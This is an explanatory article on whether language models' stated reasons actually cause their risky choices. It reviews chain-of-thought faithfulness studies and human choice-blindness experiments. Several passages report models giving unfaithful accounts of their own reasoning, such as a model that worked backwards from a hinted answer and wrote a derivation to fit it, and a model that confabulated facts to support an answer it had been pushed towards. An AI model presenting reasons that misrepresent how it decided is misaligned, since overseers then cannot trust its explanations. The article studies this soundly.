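# Post hoc rationalisation in language models' risky choices

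## Risky choices, stated reasons and what it means for a reason to cause a choice

Post hoc rationalisation means making a choice first and coming up with reasons for it afterwards. Psychologists have studied it in people at least since 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report why they acted. The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, because they often write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a model picks a safe option over a risky one, the passage can look identical whether it produced the choice or the model settled on the choice first and wrote the passage to fit.

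A risky choice is a choice between options whose outcomes have known or learnable probabilities. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, give an example from research with human participants. Option A pays $27 for sure. Option B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10% probability. The problem belongs to choices13k, a dataset that grew out of the almost 10,000 gambles in Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*.

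An option's expected value is its average payoff, the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For Option B that is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $22.50 + $9.20 = $31.70, or $4.70 more than the sure thing. Someone who takes the lottery can cite that difference and the fact that the worst outcome is only $2 less than the sure $27, while someone who takes the $27 can cite the fact that the lottery pays less nine times out of ten. All of these reasons are true, and a language model can argue fluently for either choice, so a reason's plausibility is no evidence that it produced the choice.

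Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason in writing about gambles and then predict what share of people would take each option. Its reasoning cited expected value and risk aversion far more than anything else. As a control, the team replaced the human choices with those of a simulated chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning shifted towards expected value but still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which had no part in producing those choices. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt still suggested a task about human choice. The result shows that a model's written reasoning can include a familiar reason that played no part in the choices being predicted, but it isn't direct evidence about the model's own motives, because the model was predicting the choices of others.

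### The terms for risky choice

A chooser who always takes the higher expected value is risk-neutral. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use that chooser as a benchmark for 20 language models, under the name *economicus*. They describe departures from it with formulas from prospect theory, the account of human choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. One formula turns a payoff *x* into a subjective value:

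v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses.

The other turns a probability *p* into the weight it carries in the decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The parameter σ measures risk preference. At σ = 1, value rises in proportion to money. Below 1, each further dollar of gain adds less value than the one before, which makes the chooser risk-averse about gains. λ measures loss aversion, so at λ = 2 a loss weighs twice as much as a gain of the same size. γ controls probability weighting, with values below 1 overweighting small probabilities and values above 1 underweighting them. β sets how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher value, and near zero the choice is close to a coin toss. In their main analysis, Ge and colleagues drop λ and fit one β for gains and another for losses, because choices among pure losses cannot separate λ from β.

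Under these formulas, "I am risk-averse" explains taking the $27 less well than it seems to. If the chooser takes the probabilities at face value, the sure sum they would accept in place of the lottery falls from $31.70 towards $28.48 as σ falls from 1 towards 0, so no positive σ makes $27 the better option. A chooser with σ = 1 would prefer the $27 only if they treated the 10% chance as if it were under 3%. Loss aversion could also explain the choice, but every outcome is a gain, so λ matters only if the chooser already regards the $27 as theirs. The lottery then becomes a 90% chance of losing $2 and a 10% chance of winning $65, and turning it down makes sense only if λ exceeds about 3.6. "I prefer to be safe" fits either explanation, but it also fits a value curve steeper than these formulas allow, a special liking for certainty (the certainty effect), or noise in the choice.

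### Why gambles are a hard case

Most research on chains of thought uses questions with a right answer, so accuracy gives a first hint of whether the reasoning helped. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested Google's Gemma 2 9B with and without written reasoning. Reasoning first raised the model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but its accuracy at spotting anachronisms barely changed, from 87.4% to 87.8%.

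No such score exists for the $27 gamble. Taking the sure money is not a mistake, and a model that departs from expected value may have a preference, a bias or a faulty calculation. Gambles in which one option beats the other whatever happens are an exception, but they reveal little about attitudes to risk. An experimenter testing what the reasoning does must therefore count changed choices instead of wrong answers. This measure is noisier, since a model may take the lottery on one run and the $27 on the next. Ge and colleagues asked each model each question ten times and worked with the proportions. If a model takes the lottery in six runs out of ten, one reversal after an edit to its reasoning is very weak evidence that the edit changed the choice.

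Researchers must also choose which words to study, because a model can give its reasons in a chain of thought before its answer or in an explanation after it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that decide how to act from what they see, calls these arrangements "think-then-act" and "decide-then-explain". In the second arrangement, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision because it was written afterwards, though it may still describe the decision correctly.

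A self-report is a model's description of its general tendencies, such as its answers to a questionnaire about how willing it is to take risks. "I am usually cautious" describes a pattern across many choices, so one gamble can neither confirm nor refute it.

Experiments do not always make these distinctions. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice "plus one brief sentence for explanation", and acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining after. The instruction to explain is part of the prompt, so it can shift a choice even when the explanation comes too late to affect it.

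### Good reasons and operative reasons

Philosophers have long distinguished a reason that favours an action from the reason for which someone acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, but the government may have acted because some members had money in a low-sugar drinks firm. Reducing obesity would then still be a good reason for the tax, but not the reason, or not the whole reason, the government acted. Donald Davidson argued from this distinction that reasons must be causes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains his view, a person may have many reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and only causation can pick out which one. Similarly, the extra $4.70 favours the lottery whoever is choosing, but that doesn't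 establish that it caused a particular chooser to pick the lottery.

For a language model, that further fact could take three forms. The reasons may produce the choice, as when the model works out $31.70 in its chain of thought and takes the lottery because of that figure. Or the choice may produce the reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from mathematics, in which a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, including an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen the 0.8 to reach it. Finally, a hidden state may produce both the reasons and the choice. A leaning towards caution forms as the model reads the prompt, then separately shapes the words about safety and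 the selection of the $27, so the two agree without one causing the other.

Telling these apart requires changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an analysis of this sort in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, and Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended it to models trained to reason at length in *Correlation or Causation*. They replaced parts of a model's reasoning with random content, or planted a wrong suggestion in the instructions, and measured the change in accuracy. With random reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at addition. A planted suggestion lowered its accuracy at addition to 82.6%. Fu and colleagues class the multiplication as a causal chain, running from instruction to reasoning to answer, and the addition as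 a common cause, where the reasoning explains a belief that the model already held. Since both results come from one model doing arithmetic, there is good reason to distrust any general verdict on whether a model rationalises. Fu and colleagues also recognise mixed cases, where instruction and reasoning both affect the answer, and cases where neither manipulation has an effect, which they liken to memorisation.

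Reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily cause it. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on anything before it, including the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path that runs from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer from a shortcut that runs straight from the prompt to the answer. In its example of the shortcut, a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

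The stated reasons may not have decided the choice even when the answer depends on the chain of thought. A model that leans towards the $27 from the start may write a chain of thought slanted towards the $27, and then base its answer on that text. Removing the text might well change the choice, even though the text only passed on a decision already made. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) treats this as a possible form of planning ahead, in which the model commits early to an answer and then writes a justification for it.

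### Three questions to ask of any stated reason

The evidence becomes easier to read when three questions stay separate.

1. Had the model settled its answer before the reasoning began?
2. Does the answer depend on the text of the reasoning?
3. Are the reasons in the text the ones that mattered?

Cox and colleagues call an answer that the model has settled in advance a pre-committed answer. Such an answer may still depend on the text, and the reasons given for it may be true.

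One hypothetical model registers the lottery's higher average as soon as it reads the gamble, settles on Option B, and then writes a chain of thought that compares $31.70 with $27. It still takes the lottery when the chain of thought is deleted, so the text did not affect its choice, although the stated reason is accurate. A second model leans towards the $27 but switches when an experimenter replaces its reasoning with a confident case for the lottery, so the text overrides its pre-committed answer. A third has no leaning when it starts to write, but its habit of favouring whichever option comes first in the prompt determines which considerations it brings up. Its answer depends on the text, but the text doesn't mention the order of the options, which mattered most.

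Something like the second case has been observed in real models, though not in choices between gambles. Cox and colleagues intervened on the reasoning of five small models across four tasks. Deleting the reasoning changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed far more answers, including over half of them in every model on the anachronism task. These models did not need the reasoning to reach an answer, but they followed bad reasoning when they were given it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a model needs its chain of thought and whether the chain of thought constrains what comes next.

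Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, a definition that bears on all three questions. Barez and colleagues break it into four requirements. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing "the lottery averages more" with its opposite should make a difference. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some other factor. The reasoning must be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause but not every internal computation. And it should be sound, which means following proper standards of inference. The last requirement differs from the others because bad reasoning can still be reported accurately, as when a model miscalculates the average as $21.70, takes the $27 for that reason, and says so. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, since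 a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call the four requirements jointly necessary. Only the first three matter for finding out what caused a choice.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data. This is unsurprising, because the term covers so much.

Two narrower terms are easier to define. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs retroactively to justify a predetermined answer, rather than to show how it actually decided. This definition combines the first and third questions, which are better kept separate because reasons can come after a choice and still be correct, as they did for the imaginary model that settled on the lottery because of its higher average. Confabulation means fluently stating false facts or false reasons to account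 for a choice. In people it involves no intent to deceive, and the term does not imply intent in a model either. For example, when Cox and colleagues artificially pushed a model towards the wrong answer to a question about sport, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the conclusion that this would support.

### Looking inside the model

Reading and editing text can only partly answer the first question, because a decision made before the text is written must be somewhere else. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes each piece of text. If the model already leans towards one option when it finishes reading the gamble, those numbers should contain some trace of that leaning.

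Researchers can look for the trace with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. To build the version that Cox and colleagues use, one would collect activations from many gambles at the last position before the reasoning starts, then subtract the average for runs that ended in the safe option from the average for runs that ended in the risky one. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a new gamble is scored by how closely its activations line up with it. Researchers usually report the probe's success as an AUC (or AUROC), the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn risky case above a randomly drawn safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

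*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations from the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the reasoning itself, so a probe that succeeds there is no evidence of an early decision. In that study's own model, the decision formed late. Probes on activations from the first three-quarters of the reasoning did hardly better than the text-only baseline, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, while probes on activations from the end reached 0.976.

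Even a successful early probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it. Steering tests whether it matters, by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where *h* is the original activation, *v* the direction and α the strength of the push. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, use this method to ask whether models that decide whether to call a software tool think first and then decide, or the reverse. If a push along the "risky" direction turns a choice of the $27 into a choice of the lottery, the direction has some causal influence. A hard enough push in any direction can scramble a model, though, so Cox and colleagues compare each result with a push of equal size in an unrelated direction. They also applied the push at every position after the prompt, including the final answer, which means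 that some of the effect may come from tipping the answer directly and not from altering an earlier belief.

Probes and steering require the researcher to choose a distinction in advance, such as safe against risky, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separately trained network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might track talk of danger and another talk of money. This method is most relevant to the third question because it gives researchers a list of candidate causes to compare with the reasons the model states.

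*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on five models and four reasoning benchmarks, and found considerable overlap between the features active when a model answered directly and those active when it reasoned first. The overlap alone did not show whether the shared features caused the answer, which took a separate causal test. Some shared features that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. In the gamble, a feature for danger could cause the model to choose the $27 while its chain of thought discussed only averages.

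## Experiments on people who explain their risky choices

Because psychologists cannot delete a person's reasoning and run the choice again, they control some fact about the choice that the person doesn't know, such as the order of goods on a table or which option is recorded as their choice. They then ask the person for reasons and check the answer against that fact. Most of this research uses consumer goods and photographs, and only a few studies involve risk.

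### Stockings and faces

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, picked the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of shoppers picked the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers raised the possibility. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices without examining their own thinking. Instead, they give a plausible theory of why anyone would make such a choice, which an onlooker could also supply.

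Ben Newell and David Shanks disputed this conclusion in a 2014 review of claims about unconscious influences on decisions. They argue that the shoppers were asked about the wrong cause. If a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and keeps the latest when she can't tell them apart, she will tend to choose a pair on the right. Position set the order of inspection, but she decided by comparing quality, so she is correct to say that she was judging quality. On their view, researchers who want a fair test of self-knowledge should ask people about the information that directly drove their choice, before they have had time to forget it.

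This objection doesn't cover everything a shopper might say. The stockings were identical, so anyone who said the chosen pair had a finer weave was wrong. But a reason can leave out a distant cause without being false. This also applies to gambles, where the order of the options can influence the choice, as the position of the stockings did.

Choice blindness experiments go further and change the choice itself. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes the 2005 study that introduced the method. Its 120 participants compared pairs of photographs of women's faces, pointed to the one they found more attractive, and then explained why. On a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants objected to only 13% of these switches at the time. In the rest, they usually explained a choice they had not made,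 sometimes by citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The team found very few differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices. Fluency and detail therefore did not distinguish true accounts from false ones, but this does not show that participants also invented their accounts of real choices.

However, whether people report a switch during the task is a poor measure of whether they noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which switched their choice eight times. They reported 56% of the switches during the task. The experimenters then revealed the trick and asked them to mark the switched pairs on a sheet showing every pair. They marked 84% of them, including 115 of the 138 they had not reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at those switches,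 as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had come up with reasons for the picture on the screen.

Those eight knew or suspected that the picture was not theirs and went along with the task, so they were not confabulating. How far this applies to the original study is uncertain. When the same team used faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they had not reported, which makes a real failure to notice more plausible. In an earlier eye-tracking study, researchers interpreted wider pupils as a sign of mental effort without awareness. In a thesis on choice blindness, Vogel also found that people still miss false feedback when instructed to look for it, so politeness can't be the whole explanation.

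### Switched pension funds

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to a decision about risk, which involves probabilities and payoffs that a choice between faces does not. They recruited 100 people in Ireland, two of whom withdrew, and showed them brochures from fictional pension companies. Each brochure listed ten to twelve funds, from low risk to high risk. Participants chose three to six funds, divided an imaginary contribution among them and handed in the form. About five seconds later, the portfolio appeared on a screen and they gave their reasons for each fund in it.

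In two of the five rounds, one fund on the screen was not the one participants had chosen. The experimenters swapped in a fund with a similar level of risk in the second round and a much riskier or much safer one in the fourth. Participants noticed 24.5% of the similar swaps and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones.

The experiment stopped as soon as someone noticed a switch, so the 24 people who spotted the similar fund never saw the dissimilar one. The overall detection rate depends on how they are counted. If the second count excludes them, participants detected 49 of 172 switches, or 28.5%. If all 24 would have spotted the second switch as well, the figure rises to 73 of 196, or 37.2%. Either way, participants missed most switches, including some that changed how much risk they were taking.

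People's explanations of those switches are more informative than the detection rate. McLaughlin and Somerville had recordings of 115 explanations from trials on which the participant didn't notice the switch, and independent raters sorted them. In 71 cases (62%), the explanation described the fund that the person had originally chosen. One participant had picked a low-risk fund of US and European bonds, which was then replaced with a fund called Futura Biotech. The participant explained that Futura Biotech held European government bonds and was "still very safe", which was a good description of the original fund.

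Only 23 explanations (20%) fitted the substitute and clashed with the original. For example, another participant who had chosen the same bond fund praised the boom in Asia after seeing an Asian fund on the screen. The remaining 21 were vague, irrelevant or missing. The raters were told to be cautious with ambiguous cases, so 20% may be too low, and they agreed with one another on only 71% of the explanations. Still, the largest group seem to have remembered why they chose and failed to check the fund on the screen, so a missed switch does not always mean a made-up reason.

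An explanation based on attention also fits the pattern of who noticed. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of detection by about 4 percentage points, each correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge raised it by 8, and each extra fund lowered it by 6. Willingness to take risks made no detectable difference. No money was at stake, and McLaughlin and Somerville regard experiments with real payments as the most important next step.

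### False feedback about gambles

A gamble between two stated sums has fewer details to overlook than a pension portfolio, which has many parts and whose risks are described in words. Johansson and colleagues describe an early experiment with such gambles, including a choice between a certain loss of £50 and a 45% chance of losing £100. The experimenters reversed some of the participants' answers before showing them again. Very few participants noticed, and they were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own.

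Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences* (2022), tested the effect of false feedback on later choices. Their 240 British participants each made 63 choices between a sure amount and a gamble for £400. A typical pair offered £5.20 for certain or a 1% chance of £400, which has an expected value of £4. The sure amounts were set both above and below the gamble's expected value, and the probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. Half the participants chose between gains and half between losses.

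Everyone then saw the 63 pairs again, with the option they had supposedly chosen highlighted, and chose once more. The highlight was correct for half of the participants and always on the option they had rejected for the others. In a third round, everyone chose again without a highlight. The researchers scored each person from 0 (always risk-seeking) to 1 (always risk-averse).

| Score for risk aversion | Gains | Losses |
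|---|---|---|
| First round, false-feedback group | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Second round, with false highlights | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Third round, no highlights | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Third round, correct-feedback group | 0.87 | 0.24 |

False feedback made people less cautious about gains and more cautious about losses, and some of the shift lasted after the highlights were gone. The average participant remained risk-averse about gains, so the shift was far from a complete reversal.

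Participants may have believed the highlights, concluded that they were bolder or more timid than they had thought, and chosen accordingly. Or they may have clicked the highlighted option as a default, then stayed consistent in the third round with their actual second-round choices. Kusev and colleagues found that second-round preferences statistically accounted for the effect of feedback on the third round, which fits both explanations. Participants gave no reasons for their choices, so the experiment is about the stability of risk preferences and only indirectly about rationalisation. They were also paid a flat £1 whatever they chose.

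*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) used real payments to test whether choosing a lottery makes people like it more, and found little sign that it does. To avoid deceiving participants, the experiment made the first choice obvious. One target lottery, for example, paid £4.70 with 32% probability and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants chose it over a plainly worse lottery, while others rejected it for a plainly better one. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was better in some respects and worse in others. Across eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had earlier rejected them. The analysis included 586 participants, enough to detect a fairly small effect.

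The two results are compatible. Someone who takes a lottery because it pays more in every respect learns nothing about their own attitude to risk, whereas someone who is told that they gambled on £400 when they could have had a sure sum apparently does. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result is therefore evidence against the idea that choosing automatically creates a preference, but they did not test what happens when people hold a false belief about a difficult choice.

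*Risk preferences 2* (Jarvstad and Ubiali, 2022) is a registered plan for a study in which participants would make 40 choices between gambles and rate their confidence in each. After a personality questionnaire, they would see the gambles again with their earlier choices marked, five of them falsely, and decide whether to keep them. A control group would get no false feedback, which matters because people often change their minds about gambles without prompting. The researchers predicted that confidence, and the gap in expected value between the options, would affect how many false choices people accepted. No results appear to be public from this study or from an experiment by Scholten on choice blindness and risk preferences in five kinds of decision.

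### A false reason or a changed choice

Suppose someone takes the sure $27, hears that they took the lottery, and says, "I liked the chance of $92." They may be mistaken about what they chose, and so about what they prefer. Or their choice may have changed, because believing that they took the lottery has led them to prefer it. In that case, the reason they give accurately describes how they now feel. The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggested this second reading for the face experiments.

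Later behaviour offers some support for it. Johansson and colleagues describe a follow-up in which participants saw the same pairs of faces twice. They picked the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no switch, but only 56% of the time after a switch. After a switch, they also gave higher ratings to the face they had originally rejected, even when it appeared on its own at the end of the experiment. A mistake about which card they had pointed to would not obviously cause these changes. Kusev and colleagues' third round offers similar evidence for gambles.

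The choice-change reading implies that people can know what they prefer when they speak, but it doesn't imply that they know why. A participant who says "I chose her because of the earrings" is still wrong about the original choice, and if the preference came from a false belief about which face they had picked, the earrings didn't cause that either. Similarly, the $92 may be a good reason to like the lottery, and the person may sincerely endorse it, even if the experimenter's false report is what caused the preference.

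The two readings also predict different choices when the same gamble is offered again. A person whose choice has changed should take the lottery, while one who has only lost track of what they did should go back to the $27. Offering the gamble again is therefore a better test than asking for a longer explanation, although the second choice may also reflect a wish to appear consistent.

### False memories of what a gamble paid

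In all of these studies, the false beliefs were about people's own choices. People can also hold false beliefs about the options, most easily when nobody tells them the odds and they have to learn from experience what each option pays.

Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), in *Biased confabulation in risky choice*, ran three preregistered experiments of this kind. In two of them, participants chose repeatedly between coloured doors to earn points. In the first, the safe door in a low-value pair paid 300 to 390 points. The risky door was equally likely to pay 100 to 190 or 500 to 590, so the two had the same average. In a high-value pair, the safe door paid 700 to 790 and the risky door was equally likely to pay 500 to 590 or 900 to 990. Participants chose the risky door about 25 percentage points more often in the high-value pair than in the low-value pair, as if the highest and lowest payouts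 counted for more than they should.

Afterwards the researchers asked people to type every payout they could remember for each door. Only 3% to 5% of their answers matched payouts they had received, but between 63% and 73% fell in the right range for the door. For the risky doors, they gave more numbers from the extreme range than from the middling one. They also misjudged the averages. In the first experiment, they estimated that the low-value risky door paid 96 points less on average than its safe partner and that the high-value risky door paid 86 points more, though the averages in each pair were equal.

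The figure for exact recall is hard to reconcile with the design of the third experiment. Each door appeared 60 times, and a safe door had only 90 possible payouts, so a number guessed at random from the right range would match one already shown about half the time. The findings about ranges and averages do not depend on that figure and are more reliable.

In the third experiment, participants made no choices. They clicked on one door at a time and read the number as the amount of cash in somebody's house. Their memories were again biased towards extremes, so people did not need to defend a choice to develop the distorted memory. Mason and colleagues conclude that the memory bias drives the choice bias, but their evidence for this is weaker. For low-value doors in the first experiment, people who recalled more low payouts took fewer risks (a correlation of −0.53). The equivalent correlation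 in the second experiment was only −0.15 and not statistically significant, and the correlations for high-value doors were not significant either.

Mason and colleagues call the invented payouts confabulations and liken them to made-up explanations, since in both cases people fill a gap with something that fits their general experience. The two are very different, though, when the question is what caused a choice. Someone who says "I avoided that door because it pays less than the other one" is wrong about the payouts, but has still given the true cause of their choice if that belief put them off. By contrast, "I took the $27 because the lottery usually pays less" is correct about the lottery, but it is a made-up explanation if the speaker actually took the $27 because it came first on the page.

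Checking whether a stated reason is factually correct will therefore misidentify rationalisations. The person with the false memory would fail the check despite reporting honestly and accurately on their own mind, while the person whose true statement had nothing to do with their choice would pass.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

The experiments so far concern whether people's explanations accurately describe choices they have already made. Explaining can also change what people prefer. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students only rated the jams, while others first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The first group's ratings correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.55, and the second group's at only 0.11.

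Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for taste, but the students were randomly assigned to write down reasons or not, so giving reasons must have caused the difference between the groups. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people dwell on features that are easy to put into words, and then form an opinion to match. If that is right, the reasons influenced the ratings even though they may have been poor descriptions of what the students would otherwise have liked. People asked to explain a gamble might likewise focus on whatever is easiest to say about it, such as "it's a sure thing" or "it pays more on average".

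Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky argued in *Reason-Based Choice* (1993) that people often decide by looking for a reason to justify one option over the other. An experiment that Tversky and Shafir published in 1992 shows how this could work for gambles. Participants imagined a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100, then considered playing again. The share who accepted the second gamble was 69% when they imagined having won the first, 59% when they imagined having lost, and only 36% when they did not yet know the result.

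This is odd, because the first toss has to end in a win or a loss, and most people would play again in either case. Tversky and Shafir argue that winners play because they can't end up behind, and losers play because they can get their money back. A person who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and so declines. On this account, people's reasons influence their choices. However, the participants did not have to state their reasons, so the researchers inferred them from the pattern of choices. In 2001, Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce the result for gambles.

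Reasons that people make up after a choice can still affect their later choices. In a study of political opinions, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave participants false feedback about their survey answers. Some participants only had to acknowledge the false answer, while others had to explain why they held that view. Attitudes moved towards the false answer in both groups and were still different a week later, but they moved much further among those who had given an explanation. People who convince themselves that they wanted the lottery could similarly become more willing to gamble next time, although nobody seems to have run this experiment with gambles.

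### Thinking aloud while choosing

Nisbett and Wilson's participants, and the people in the choice-switching studies, explained their choices after making them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that psychologists should not judge all verbal reports by explanations given afterwards. People who think aloud during a task only have to put into words what they are already attending to, while people who are asked later why they did something have to recall what they were thinking, or infer it if they can't. Ericsson and Simon accepted that such inferences are often wrong, but denied that this discredits thinking aloud.

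Their theory predicts that voicing thoughts will not change performance, but having to explain or justify them will. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud slowed people down but made no other measurable difference to their performance. People performed better when they were told to explain or describe their thinking.

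That is good evidence that speaking does not usually disrupt thought, but these studies mostly measured accuracy. The meta-analysis therefore can't rule out that speaking makes people more cautious about gambles, or more inclined to calculate. To test this, researchers would have to give the same gambles to people who talk and people who stay silent, and compare how often each group takes the risk.

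Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson have used the think-aloud method to study risky choice, in papers cited in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025). One of these, *Text2Decision*, written with a colleague, uses people's spoken thoughts about gambles to decode the hidden variables behind their decisions. Such studies can show whether people's words help predict their choices beyond what the payoffs and probabilities predict. They can't by themselves show that the spoken thoughts caused the choice, because an early leaning towards one option could have shaped both.

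Thinking aloud also gives an incomplete record, because people can voice only what they are aware of. The shoppers may never have consciously considered the position of the stockings, in which case even an honest record of every conscious thought would omit it.

### From people to models

These findings may not carry over to language models. A model's chain of thought looks like thinking aloud, and an explanation that follows its answer looks like the reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected, but the resemblance is not enough reason to trust the first and doubt the second. Ericsson and Simon's case rests on the claim that people's speech draws on thoughts they are having anyway. This may not be true of a language model's written reasoning, which is an output that training can shape directly. Models also learn from enormous amounts of human explanation, so a model could write "I'd rather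 be safe" because people usually say so about sure payments, whatever made it pick the $27.

Choice blindness experiments are hard to apply to language models for a different reason. A person who accepts the wrong face has lost track of something they knew a few seconds earlier. A model's earlier answer is part of the text it reads before continuing, so if an experimenter replaces that answer and runs the model again, the model may have no other record of what it chose. Accepting the switch would then be a reasonable inference, and researchers need other ways to tell whether the original choice left a trace.

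The human experiments show that a sincere, fluent reason can be wrong, and Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment shows that giving reasons can change a judgement. But the experiments provide very little evidence about whether a person had settled on an answer before starting to reason. They also cannot establish a general rate of rationalisation, since people objected to 13% of switches with one set of photographs and 56% with another. Better-designed questions would not fill these gaps. With a model, researchers can repeat the same gamble hundreds of times and study both issues more directly.

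## Comparing models' stated reasons with the pattern of their choices

Researchers can present the same gamble repeatedly without access to a model's internals, so they can do this even with commercial models that they can only prompt. They can ask for reasons in some runs but not others and see whether the choices change. They can also infer from many choices what seems to influence a model, and compare that with the reasons it gives.

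### Does asking for reasons change the choice?

Ge and colleagues tested this on gambles. They gave their 20 models three pairs of options under three sets of instructions. The models had to give only their choice, their choice with a one-sentence explanation, or their choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payouts from which the model had to infer them.

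The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the risk-neutral *economicus*. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and depended heavily on which option came first.

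Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most conversational models closer to *economicus*. Asking for mathematics often moved them away again, even though *economicus* decides by arithmetic. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may write more in response without reasoning any better. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was less like *economicus* with either request than with none. Four of the seven reasoning models barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and the other two shifted only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

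The four models' stable choices don't show that their explanations were faithful. A reasoning model has probably worked through the gamble before it answers, whatever its instructions, so asking for one more sentence of explanation is unlikely to change its choice much.

The shifts in the conversational models are harder to interpret. They are evidence that asking for an explanation affects the models' choices, but the study did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. The shifts could therefore come from what the models wrote or only from the instruction to explain, which may push a model towards whichever option is easier to defend. A better design would fix the order. Comparing "choose, then explain" with "choose" would measure the effect of expecting to explain, and comparing "explain, then choose" with "choose, then explain" would measure the added effect of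 writing the reasons first.

The study also cannot show whether models are unusual in this respect. Ge and colleagues recruited 360 people in the United States as well, but did not put them through all the explanation conditions.

### Choices made with no reasoning at all

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed the reasoning altogether. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, the smallest unit of text a model writes, so they had no room to give reasons before answering. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns vary. (This σ is unrelated to the one in prospect theory.) The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

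V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²,

and estimated β from its choices. A positive β means risk aversion.

In one of their examples, Option A offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B offers a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. R is 125 for A and 544 for B, so B is worth more if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a positive β no higher than 0.012, so by this formula they are all risk-averse but should still choose B, the riskier portfolio. If a model explained that choice by saying "I like risk", the explanation would contradict its pattern of choices.

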